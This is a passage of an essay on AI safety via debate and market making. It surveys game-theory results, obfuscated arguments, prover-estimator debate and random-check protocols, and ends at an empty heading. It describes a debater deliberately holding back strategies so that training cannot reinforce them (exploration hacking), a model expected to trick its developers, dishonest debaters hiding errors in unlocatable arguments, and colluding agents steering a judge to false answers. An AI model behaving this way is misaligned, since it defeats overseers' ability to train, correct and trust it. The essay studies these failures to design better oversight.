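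Players may not find a game's equilibrium even when one exists. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player always makes the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle forever, much as the predictor and the adversary did over the last argument. If each makes the best reply to the other's whole history of moves, the proportions of heads and tails approach one half for both players, which is the equilibrium. Shah believed one could prove that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, reaches the equilibrium of debate. Proofs of this kind concern games small enough for a player to keep a full record and calculate the best reply, whereas a neural network adjusts its weights a little at a time.

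The proofs have since become much more general. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) considers players who use Bayes' rule to predict what the others will do. They can learn to predict each other only if each starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others use. This is hard to arrange because those strategies depend in turn on predictions about the first player. The paper describes a class of strategies that meets the condition for any game a computer could run, and proves that some of them come arbitrarily close to equilibrium, even when the players don't know the rules at the start. But a computer could only approximate these strategies through a calculation with no definite end, so a developer can't use the result to predict how a trained language model will behave.

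Buhl and colleagues address this problem in the first main claim of their safety case for an AI research agent. A developer would have to show that training has reached an approximate *global* equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by adopting any other policy, however different from its own. In a *local* equilibrium, small changes wouldn't help much, but a large one might. For example, a debater might have polished its summaries of other people's reports until no slight adjustment would improve its results, but never tried asking for the original data, which might improve them.

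They expected the local part to be fairly easy. Developers can observe that further training brings smaller and smaller gains, and check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. To show that the equilibrium is also global, they would need three further pieces of evidence, and Buhl and colleagues were frank about how little of it exists:

- That good enough models exist. They would want a mathematical proof that two debaters with realistic amounts of computing power can play the equilibrium.
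- That training can find these models in a reasonable time. A computer can quickly solve games of a related type when it can list every situation in a table, but nobody can list every possible debate. A debater may also struggle to turn what it has picked up from many examples into an explicit argument.
- That training does not stop somewhere else. It could get stuck at a local equilibrium, and they had no good evidence that it wouldn't.

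Their guess, which they called mostly a hunch, was that the most likely obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might hold back a good type of counterargument to keep people from learning about it. To an observer, the debaters would seem to have run out of things to say.

Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out, which they called a major gap in their case, but they suggested some approaches. Developers could take many samples from a model they trust and keep the best, to estimate how well the debater should be able to perform. They could also freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's results hardly fall, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. A similar check would suit market making. Developers could freeze the predictor and train a new adversary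 against it. If the new adversary cannot move the price, the price is settled relative to more than one adversary.

Debate has a target equilibrium, but nobody has shown that training reaches it. For market making, even the target equilibrium is in doubt unless the adversary is myopic in Hubinger's strict sense.

### When to stop

A run can end after a fixed number of rounds or when the price stops changing, and the choice hardly matters for a question that people settle quickly. A commenter asked Hubinger about a slower case, in which someone asks an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" In the commenter's view, humanity is still far from reflective equilibrium on that question after more than three centuries. For instance, people still don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading wildly when speech is free.

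With a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn to forecast what the person from 1690 thinks after, say, ten arguments. The commenter expected that opinion to be close to random, since it would depend mainly on the person's prior beliefs and psychology. This would do less harm if the person stayed near 50% until the matter was clearer, but most people find that hard.

Continuing the run until the price is stable might take centuries, and it might never end if the judge is swayed by the latest argument. The commenter therefore suggested discarding any question that takes too long. But then the predictor trains only on questions that settle quickly, and people will want to ask it about others. Suppose every training question settles within 20 arguments. A predictor that forecasts the judge's opinion after 50 arguments and one that forecasts her settled opinion will give the same answers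 to all of them. Their losses will be identical, so training won't favor the one Hubinger wants. The two differ only on questions that are still unsettled after 50 arguments, such as the one from 1690.

The commenter asked what kind of error it would be if training produced the 50-argument predictor. Hubinger called it an *inner alignment* failure, meaning that the model pursues a different aim from the one its training rewards, though he found the distinction unclear. He was more worried about other outcomes. He guessed that if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time, the model would try to trick them. If it wasn't deceptive, he thought it would probably pursue "some weird proxies" for the judge's settled opinion.

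Some questions that take a long time to settle are also urgent. The commenter imagined people who must quickly decide whether to join a proposed system of government run by AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that is extorting resources from them. Hubinger said he would like people to avoid irreversible decisions while they were still working things out, but admitted this might not be possible.

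Stopping when the price is stable has a weakness even for quick questions, because no test outside the procedure determines when it has finished. The forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* finds the same feature in several proposals for safe AI and in reflective equilibrium, where someone revising her moral views stops when she no longer feels any urge to change them. The post argues that if she made a mistake at the start, she is likely to stop at a false equilibrium.

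### Persuaders who speak in turn

In economists' models of several people trying to persuade a decision-maker one after another, her opinion settles very quickly. In a 2020 presentation of their work, Fei Li and Peter Norman used the example of a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which each side hired statistical experts to analyse the admissions data and testify. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) explains the rules of this type of model. Every persuader, or *sender*, can investigate the facts directly and sees the tests that earlier senders commissioned and their results. The decision-maker sees all these tests and results too, so a sender can add information but not take any away, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model.

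Suppose a council will close a well if it thinks the chance of contamination is at least 50%, and it starts at 30%. A residents' group wants the well closed and the water company wants it open. If only the group can commission a test, its best choice is one that always gives an alarm when the well is contaminated and gives a false alarm 3/7 of the time when it is clean. An alarm then raises the council's estimate to exactly 50%, so the council closes the well 60% of the time, twice as often as it would if it knew the truth.

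If the company can speak after the group, it responds to an alarm by commissioning a test that detects contamination in only one contaminated well in a hundred. This test almost always finds nothing, and the council's probability of contamination then falls to 49.75%, so the well stays open. Foreseeing this, the group does best to commission a conclusive test at the start, which closes the well in the 30% of cases where it is contaminated and leaves the company nothing to add. The same happens if the company speaks first, so in either order the council learns the truth from the first speaker and the second keeps quiet.

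Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, solved the general case by reasoning backwards from the last speaker. According to the talk abstract of Norman's *Sequential Persuasion*, an equilibrium always exists and, apart from special cases, only one outcome is possible. There is also a simple condition under which the senders reveal everything, whatever their order. Adding a sender who speaks first never makes the result less informative. Rebuttals don't help, since Li and Norman showed that nothing changes if every sender after the first may speak only once. Wu (2023), in *Sequential Bayesian persuasion*, proved that there is always a "silent equilibrium", in which at most one sender says anything informative.

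The results are less clear-cut when speakers know less about each other. In the sequential version of *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, senders see which tests earlier senders chose but not the results. Full disclosure is always a possible outcome, whatever the order, but it may not be the only one. In some cases, senders are certain to reveal everything if they choose at the same time, but every order of speaking has an equilibrium in which they don't.

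These models support limited optimism that the verdict will settle. They assume a fixed list of speakers who plan ahead to the end and care about the decision-maker's final position. Hubinger's adversary doesn't plan ahead, and it is rewarded for moving the judge in either direction. The models also assume that the decision-maker follows Bayes' rule, whereas a judge swayed by the latest argument would let the last speaker win regardless of what the others had shown her.

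In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (November 2026), Sornwanee uses a less careful judge. Several AI agents know the true answer to a question, and each states an answer in turn after seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. If not, they debate for a fixed number of rounds, and in each round every agent gives one piece of evidence for its own answer. The judge adds up the evidence without allowing for how the agents selected it. Each piece adds 1 to an answer's score, or 1 + λ if the answer is true, where λ is a small number that is positive if the truth is slightly easier to argue for. She chooses the answer with the higher score and names one of the agents who gave it the winner. Every agent wants to win, and also has a slight preference about whether the judge is right.

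Suppose that the truth is slightly easier to argue for, that the agents would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, and that there are two possible answers, of which yes is true. With two agents, both say yes. If they disagreed, there would be one agent on each side, and the small advantage of the truth would win a long enough debate. (If the judge begins by giving the true answer one chance in ten and λ is 0.2, eleven rounds are enough.)

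With three agents, all of them say no. If the first two disagree, the last agent decides the outcome. It will share the win with one other agent either way, so its slight preference for misleading the judge makes it say no. The middle agent can foresee this. If the first agent says yes, the middle agent can say no, expect the last agent to join it, and share the win with one agent instead of two. The first agent would therefore lose by saying yes, so it says no. The others agree, because a lone dissenter would be outnumbered. The judge hears a unanimous false answer without any debate.

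Sornwanee proved that this pattern continues. Under these conditions, any even number of agents will all be right and any odd number will all be wrong, so each additional agent reverses the verdict. The pattern flips if the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the judge to be right. An even number of agents can tie, in which case the evidence decides, while an odd number always produces a majority, and the agents' preference decides which side gets it. The result depends on exact assumptions, such as that agents with the winning answer have equal chances of being picked and that all of them reason perfectly. But someone choosing the number of agents would need to know whether the truth was easier to argue for on this question, or whether the agents wanted the judge to be right.

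## What it costs to refute a false claim

In Sornwanee's model, the verdict depends on whether the truth is slightly easier to argue for than a falsehood. Irving and colleagues assumed in 2018 that it is much easier. The critic in section 3 could expose an owner that a map dealer had invented by looking up a single address, but that critic knew where to look. If a bookkeeper's two columns don't balance, she knows the ledger contains a mistake, but she may still have to read all 3,000 entries to find it.

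### Errors that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this difficulty when they tried out debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate update* (2020) describes their debates over physics problems. The judges had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but not solve the problem.

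At first, dishonest debaters steered the debate away from their weak points, or made an ambiguous statement and decided later what it had meant. New rules dealt with these tricks. Each round, the debaters had to break their answers into smaller claims and continue with only one of them, and cross-examination, which Hubinger also adopted, held each speaker to one meaning. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, with a fatal error that neither could locate, and no rule fixed this. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

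One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A fast test shows that it is not prime, so it must have factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X in the right range and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X and none between X and RSA-2048. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. If the judge wants more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range in two and makes the same claim about each half.

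The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest side, claiming that its proof that the fast test works must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step of the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest argument, so checking one step will rarely show the judge which side is honest.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that failing to find a mistake in a short proof is evidence that there isn't one, because such a mistake would be easy to find. Failing to find a factor of a huge number is not evidence in the same way, because factors are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano also drew up dishonest physics arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. These gave the judge no such clue, and at the early branches nobody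 could tell which half contained the error. The honest arguments were just as unwieldy, running to about 30 statements with less than half of each one written out. The largest disagreement over any of the smallest statements was between roughly 100% and 96%. To rule for the honest side, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single statement.

A recipe from formal logic suggests how general the trick might be. To defend a false claim F, you choose a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and your opponent can't say which without knowing whether A is true. You can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new even-chance statement. After ten rounds you have made 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. A debater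 arguing in ordinary language looks for a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest person would say, is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and would support the answer if the judge accepted it.

Cross-examination doesn't help much here. A saved copy of the speaker can answer every question consistently, because it doesn't know where the error is either. (It may know that its conclusion is false, and a tool that examines its internal computations might reveal this, but then the judge would be relying on the tool and not on a refutation.)

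Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can support an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. Their evidence came from debates between people on one school subject, and they had not systematically given the transcripts to other experts to see whether a fresh reader could find the errors. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that year, Barnes thought it plausible both that the recipe fails for many propositions and that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. So such arguments exist, but it is unclear how often a capable model could produce one.

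When a long argument with a flaw nobody can locate turns up in Hubinger's procedure, the next adversary can say only that some step is wrong. Suppose that two in three of the long arguments that reach the judge are honest, that all of them meet this same objection, and that she can't tell which are honest. If she knows the proportion, she ends at 0.67 every time. The predictor forecasts 0.67 and no adversary can move it, so the procedure has converged. Her confidence is right on average, but her verdict gives no information about the particular question in front of her. A more trusting judge might end at 0.95 every time, and the procedure would converge for her too.

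### Writing the whole argument out

A commenter on the 2020 post suggested making each debater write a complete argument in advance, so that the opponent could read it all and point to the unsupported step. Barnes agreed this would work, but only for questions whose whole argument is short enough to write down.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) turned this idea into a proof in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates the proof with a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater writes out every step of a literature review, including what a person would say about the quality of each study. The other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more effort than the review itself would take, however much effort the dishonest side puts in,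 so under these conditions it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A model may reach the answer by a short route that no person could follow. A version that people can check might take as many steps as the model had training examples. Debaters could avoid most of that work by summarising the argument and expanding only the part in dispute, but then the summaries can contain an error that neither debater can locate, as in an obfuscated argument.

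*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way to catch a speaker who claims to know what it can't. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has a factor in some range. If she confidently says no, he can produce the factor. This works only if Bob can make up problems that look just like the real ones and whose answers he secretly knows. He can't do this if, for example, the task is to find an input that a cryptographic scrambling function turns into a string of zeros, because making up a solved puzzle of that kind is as hard as solving one.

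### When the truth costs too much to defend

A refutation can also be expensive even when everyone knows its exact content. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalises Hubinger's procedure from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision the judge must make, and attaches a price to each message.

They begin with a case in which a speaker gains by leaving something out. An event has a probability of 0.1. A claim raises the judge's estimate to 0.4, and further context lowers it to 0.2. For instance, an investor might give a small company a one in ten chance of going bankrupt this year, then hear that its auditor has resigned, and then that the auditor has retired and given up all his clients. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

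Suppose the speaker's reward is the improvement in this score immediately after the message. For the case in which the company fails, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare a reward of log 0.4 − log 0.1 = 1.39 for the claim alone with log 0.2 − log 0.1 = 0.69 for the claim with its context, so the speaker does better by not mentioning the retirement. Averaged over both outcomes, using the investor's probabilities after each message, the rewards are 0.31 and 0.04, so the relative advantage of leaving out the context is even larger.

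Their remedy is to score the messages only after they stop. The judge notes what she would decide after each message, then uses everything she has heard to estimate how much each one improved her decision. A message's reward is that improvement minus its price. The investor ends at 0.2, so she estimates that moving from 0.1 to 0.4 did her harm, because 0.2 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6/0.9) is −0.05.

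| What the speakers say | Final forecast | First speaker's reward | Second speaker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, scored at once | 0.4 | 0.31 | none |
| Claim, then context from someone else | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claim and context together | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |

Under Hubinger's rule, the two speakers in the middle row could earn 0.3 and 0.2, because the rule counts only distance. A misleading claim stops earning a reward only after the predictor has learned to expect the correction. Here the misleading speaker loses the first time. The rewards also add up to the total improvement in the judge's decision, so nobody gains by splitting evidence into small pieces. The liar with six balanced documents in section 2 would earn nothing overall, because the judge would end where she began.

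But the speakers' earnings are still measured against her final opinion. If all the speakers worked together to leave the investor at 0.99, they would share about 2.2, fifty times what they could earn by informing her properly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recognise that a fixed group could collude like this, so they would let new speakers keep joining as long as anyone could profit. An outsider could then always disrupt the collusion, but only if the outsider can persuade the investor.

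They also state a theorem that if the speakers reason perfectly, the first one offers the most valuable message that nobody can profitably answer, and the others stay silent. For the investor, that message is the resignation together with the retirement.

The proof has gaps:

- It works backwards from the last speaker, in a game that has no last speaker.
- It counts any message worth zero or more as a reply. Saying nothing is worth zero, so every message has a reply and none could qualify as unanswerable. Requiring a reply to be worth more than zero would mend this.
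- It treats a profitable reply by the second speaker as proof that the first speaker chose badly. That doesn't follow, since the first speaker might earn more from a message that somebody improves on than from any message that nobody can.

A simpler argument still supports the conclusion that the second speaker stays silent. If the second speaker would gain by adding something, the first speaker could have included it and collected both rewards. This requires that one message can hold both parts, that there are finitely many things to say, and that later speakers respond to what has been said, regardless of who said it. The argument fails when messages must be short. It also doesn't show whether the first message is the one the theorem describes.

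Even an exact version of the theorem would not make the silence a sign of truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a counterexample. A judge must choose between two options, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Suppose the options are a hospital's old drug and a new one, which is in fact better. A trial favours the new drug. Anyone can point out, at almost no cost, that the patients knew which drug they were getting. A second trial in which patients didn't know would answer the objection, but it costs 100.

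If a speaker cites only the first trial, someone will raise the objection and the hospital will go back to the old drug. The speaker is scored against the hospital's final opinion, so they lose 1 for moving that opinion the wrong way. A speaker who also pays for the second trial earns 1 but spends 100. Saying nothing earns 0, so no one speaks, and the hospital's verdict never moves from the worse drug.

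Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed some measure of what it would cost to defend the right answer, but they have not done so yet. Such a bound would be loose in this example, because the speakers would stay silent whether a defence cost 2 or 100. Developers could multiply all the rewards by 200 so that the second trial pays for itself. That would waste money on a single decision worth 1, but it might make sense for a predictor that will go on to answer thousands of similar questions.

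### Rivals with unequal costs

*The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) studies what happens when one side can argue more cheaply than the other. In its model, two parties pay to inform a voter until neither wants to continue. The information is truthful and is not slanted toward either side, so any harm to the voter comes from the costs alone.

The voter's belief starts at 50%, and only the party that is behind pays for more information. Each party picks a level of belief at which it will give up. Let a be twice the distance between 50% and the first party's giving-up point, and let b be the same for the second party. A draft of *The War of Information* (Pesendorfer, 2006) shows that the first party wins with probability a/(a + b), and the voter chooses correctly with probability 1/2 + ab/(a + b).

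If both parties hold out until the voter is 80% against them, a and b are both 0.6. Each party wins half the time, and the voter is right 80% of the time. If instead the first party needs few resources to argue and holds out until the voter is 95% against it, while the second gives up at 60%, then a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. The first party wins 82% of the contests, although it is right in only half, and the voter is right 66% of the time.

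When one party's costs fall, it holds out longer and its rival gives up sooner, because continuing against a stubborn opponent is less worthwhile. A tax on the party with lower costs can therefore help the voter. In the example, a tax that made that party give up at 75% would encourage the other to hold out until about 65%, and the voter would be right 69% of the time. Gul and Pesendorfer found that such a tax helps only when the parties' costs are far enough apart. If the costs are similar, raising either party's costs makes the voter worse off.

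Hubinger's adversaries are all the same model, so neither side has more resources. How hard each side is to argue depends on the question. The true answer to one question may follow from a single photograph, while the true answer to another may take a week of calculation to establish and only a sentence to object to. In the second case, a myopic adversary with limited search will tend to find the objection.

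Pesendorfer also considers a trial in which the defendant knows the truth and the prosecutor doesn't. In one equilibrium, innocent defendants never give up and guilty ones sometimes do, so the jury takes persistence as a sign of innocence. Its belief that the defendant is innocent never falls below a certain level while the defendant continues, and an innocent defendant always wins in the end. Nothing like this can happen in market making, because a myopic adversary has no position to persist in.

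### Arguments that survive a few errors

If locating an error can be so expensive, it would help to have a debate in which nobody needs to locate it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer. Bob, the *estimator*, says only how likely her claims are to be true. After Alice has answered and Bob has given a probability for the answer, each round goes like this:

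1. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim on which she thinks he is wrong, and the next round is about that one. She also says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

In the last round, the judge rules on whatever small claim is left. Before that, Alice earns reward whenever Bob's new probabilities differ from his previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses reward when they differ in the other direction.

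Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1. If she repeats this in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so Bob's sensible doubt leaves her with almost none.

The same doubts would also defeat an honest argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice to use a *stable decomposition*, a split in which a few errors do not overturn the conclusion. They measure stability with a number ρ. If each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. Ten claims that must all be true have a ρ of 10.

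If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument, she can secure a certain positive reward on average, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes lies, a Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 70% of the time, she earns about 70% of what she would earn by always being honest. She loses if her argument is true but unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish unstable true arguments from false ones, and they would rather reject both.

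These guarantees have awkward conditions. Bob's work grows so fast with the number of sub-claims that ten multiply it by about a billion, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but constructing him by its method would require the true answers, so training has to find him some other way. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to fit the one Alice has settled on. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.

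Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved the examples from 2020, because an argument in which errors accumulate from step to step is not stable. Irving stressed that both debaters must also have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is stronger than Bob, he may doubt the wrong parts of her argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

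### Checking at random

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the example of an AI agent that must defend an assumption in a research paper it has written. The judge will accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it.

Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the assumption. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers beforehand, and his chance of picking one she lied about is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than 1/4. Ten such checks would catch her about 94% of the time.

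If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her argument fails when even one of those 50 does not. One random check would find that paper only one time in 50, and Bob must check all 50 to be certain of finding it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once.

In effect, ρ is the average number of random checks needed to catch one lie, and computer scientists call it *fractional block sensitivity*. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. How Alice combines the sub-claims determines ρ, and Bob can calculate it, along with the best probability of picking each sub-claim, by solving a standard optimisation problem. The designer sets a limit on ρ in advance.

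At each level, if Alice has given a false answer, Bob picks one of her false sub-claims with probability at least 1/ρ, and she must then defend it. After d levels, the judge rules on a small question. If Alice's original answer was false, her answer to this question is also false with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 papers, three levels and a ρ of 4, the full argument has 970,299 small questions, but one debate catches a liar with probability at least 1/64. Three hundred debates would catch her more than 99% of the time.

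The logical recipe for obfuscated arguments uses two claims at each level that must both be true, so its ρ is 2. Over ten levels, this compounds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and random checking does no better than reading every assertion. The protocol lets the designer either exclude such arguments by setting a limit on ρ below 2 or accept the work of reading every assertion, but it does not make them easy to refute.

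Better rules would not remove the need for so many questions. Li and her co-authors proved that if every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, anyone who is right at least 90% of the time must ask the judge at least 0.8 × ρᵈ small questions. However a questioner chooses a smaller number of questions, some small set of answers would reverse the conclusion, and the questioner will probably miss it. The proof assumes that all the small questions are different and that the only way to learn their answers is to ask. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does not use Bob, but one of its two methods also requires that errors in a small fraction of the human judgments leave the result unchanged.

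The new protocol also gives debaters better incentives than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both, meaning that neither could do better by lying, whatever the other does. This holds for each question, not just on average. It should make training easier, since Bob's best behaviour doesn't depend on what Alice is currently trying.

All of this assumes the judge is always right about the smallest questions. Suppose she is wrong about 1% of them, at random. An honest Alice would then have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove she had lied. A designer would have to compare the number of losses with the judge's known error rate, but a lying Alice might lose only one or two more debates in a hundred than an honest one. The comparison would also fail if Alice could steer the debate towards questions the judge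 gets wrong.

### What a stream of adversaries keeps

Hubinger's adversaries write free text. They don't have to split a claim into parts or agree on how the parts combine, and they don't lose for resting a conclusion on a bare majority. But the procedure rewards random checks, by an amount that depends on how fragile the argument is.

Suppose Alice's argument about the papers leaves a Bayesian judge with a probability of 0.80 that its assumption is true, and the next adversary checks one paper at random and reports the result honestly. If Alice cited 66 papers, the check would expose a false assumption about one time in four. It therefore has a 5% chance of lowering the judge's probability to 0 and otherwise raises it to 0.84, an average movement of 0.08. If the verdict counts as settled when no argument would move it by more than 0.01 on average, it takes nine clean checks in a row to settle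 it, at 0.98. If Alice cited only 50 papers, the first check would move the judge by less than 0.01 on average, so the verdict is settled at once, with a one in five chance that the assumption is false.

So the same stopping rule leaves the judge with a well-tested verdict in one case and an untested one in the other. An adversary who could check all 50 papers in a single argument would move her by 0.32 on average, so her final verdict also depends on how much work can go into one argument. She could protect herself by asking how many errors would overturn the conclusion, and giving little weight to an argument that one error would overturn. But she would have to work this out from prose, whereas Li's judge has a rule for combining sub-claims, and everyone agreed on that rule beforehand.

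One advantage of free text is that an adversary who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument may still attack its conclusion with a different argument, as the fast test does for RSA-2048. The judge then has to decide which of two arguments to believe when she can refute neither. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters gained less from obfuscation in free-text exchanges, mainly because they had many other ways to confuse people.

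The guarantee from repeated debates carries over least well. In the protocol with random checks, one loss in 300 debates is enough to reject Alice's answer, because an honest Alice never loses. Hubinger's predictor instead learns the average of the judge's verdicts. If a lie leaves the judge at 0.90 in 63 of 64 runs and at 0 in the one run where someone exposes it, the best forecast is 0.89. To use that exposure properly, developers would have to combine the findings from all runs on the question into one record for the judge to read.

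## Whether the judge can rely on answers she cannot check

Shah's first objection, in the discussion under Hubinger's 2020 post, was that market making needs long records for questions that debate can settle with short ones. A judge may not be able to read records that long.

Suppose the judge must state the total of 1,024 donations to a charity. She can add only two numbers at a time, and each argument may make a claim about only one such sum. The true total is £10,300.

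In a debate, Alice says £10,300 and Bob says £10,400. Bob has to support his figure, so he says that each half of the list comes to £5,200, and the judge checks that the halves make £10,400. Alice accepts his figure for the first half but says that the second half comes to £5,100. The next round is about those 512 donations and the one after it about 256. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions and the disagreement is about a single donation, which she can look up.

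In market making, an adversary can also tell her that the second half comes to £5,100. But she can't add 512 numbers, and she has no reason to trust the adversary. She can rely only on sums of figures she has already seen, so the record has to contain all 1,023 additions. Doubling the list adds one round to the debate but doubles the length of the record in market making.

Shah attributed the difference to the judge's task. In a debate she only has to decide which of two rival claims is better, following a single path through the argument. In market making she has to reach the right answer herself from the record. He concluded that market making is worse than debate because it gives worse answers if its records are as short as debate's, and takes more resources to train if they are long enough to avoid this.

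Later work supports his estimate for debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many yes-or-no facts a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one, as in section 6. The donations need 1,023 additions, so Bob can name a line with ten binary digits. The judge reads only those digits, the two numbers being added and the result.

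No protocol can do much better when every fact matters. If each bit the judge reads determines where she looks next, there are at most 1,023 places she could ever look in ten readings. With 1,024 facts, there is at least one she could never read, and the answer might depend on it.

### The comparison with complexity classes

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. *Polynomial* time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The classes that matter here are:

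- **P**: a computer can find the answer in polynomial time.
- **NP**: every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If someone says a van can visit 40 towns in under 900 km, you can check the proposed route by adding up the distances.
- **PSPACE**: a computer can find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. A typical question is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves.
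- **EXP**: a computer can find the answer in exponential time, which may double with every symbol added to the question.
- **NEXP**: every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.
- **R**: some program always stops with the right answer, given unlimited time and memory. These are the *decidable* questions.

Irving and colleagues had compared the judge to a polynomial-time computer and shown that the best possible debaters could then lead her to the right answer on any question in PSPACE. Shah likened market making to NP, because the adversary can do no more than give the judge a proof short enough for her to check. (Adding up donations is in P, so the example shows only how fast the record grows.)

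A person is not really a polynomial-time computer. Shah remarked that he can solve a small logic puzzle of a type among the hardest in NP, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a question, whereas people have fixed limits.

### Quoting the predictor's own answers

Hubinger agreed that Shah had a good point, and replied that market making can add up the donations if arguments may quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. The judge should listen to only two forms of argument:

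1. The sum of a list with one number is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

Suppose there are four donations, of £7, £5, £9 and £2. If the predictor gives £8 for the first one alone, an adversary can earn a reward by pointing at the £7, so the predictor learns to give £7. If the predictor then gives £13 for the first two donations, an adversary can cite its answers of £7 and £5, which add up to £12. Once the answers for both pairs are right, the same kind of argument corrects any wrong total for all four, which is £12 + £11 = £23.

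The general proof is by strong induction. Suppose the predictor is right about every list shorter than n. Then it is right about both halves of a list of n numbers. The judge can check the one addition that joins them, so she will accept only an argument that leads to the correct sum. If the predictor gives any other answer, an adversary can move its prediction by making that argument. A predictor that no adversary can move must therefore be right about lists of every length, and it gives the total immediately, before any argument is on the record.

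In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extended the proof from addition to any program that is certain to stop. The judge can check one step of the program. If the program stops at that step, she sees the answer herself. If not, she accepts only an argument that gives the next step correctly and then cites the predictor's answer for the rest of the program. Correct answers spread back from the last step to the first, as they spread from short lists to long ones.

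A program may fill more memory than the judge could read. Hubinger therefore considered a version with *pointers*, references to texts of any length, so that the judge opens only the part that the next step affects. This version reaches every question in R. Without pointers, the arguments cite answers to narrow questions, such as which symbol is in a certain memory cell after a certain step. The step numbers stay short even for very slow programs, since 31 digits are enough to number 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The version without pointers reaches EXP, which contains PSPACE.

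A method reaches a class if the judge has some strategy under which every optimal predictor is right about every question in the class. Hubinger stressed that the judge may still be unable to verify the answers. Irving, who had helped introduce this kind of comparison, thought R was probably not the right result for market making, given practical obstacles such as the limited supply of human judgments.

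### Trusting a predictor that is sometimes wrong

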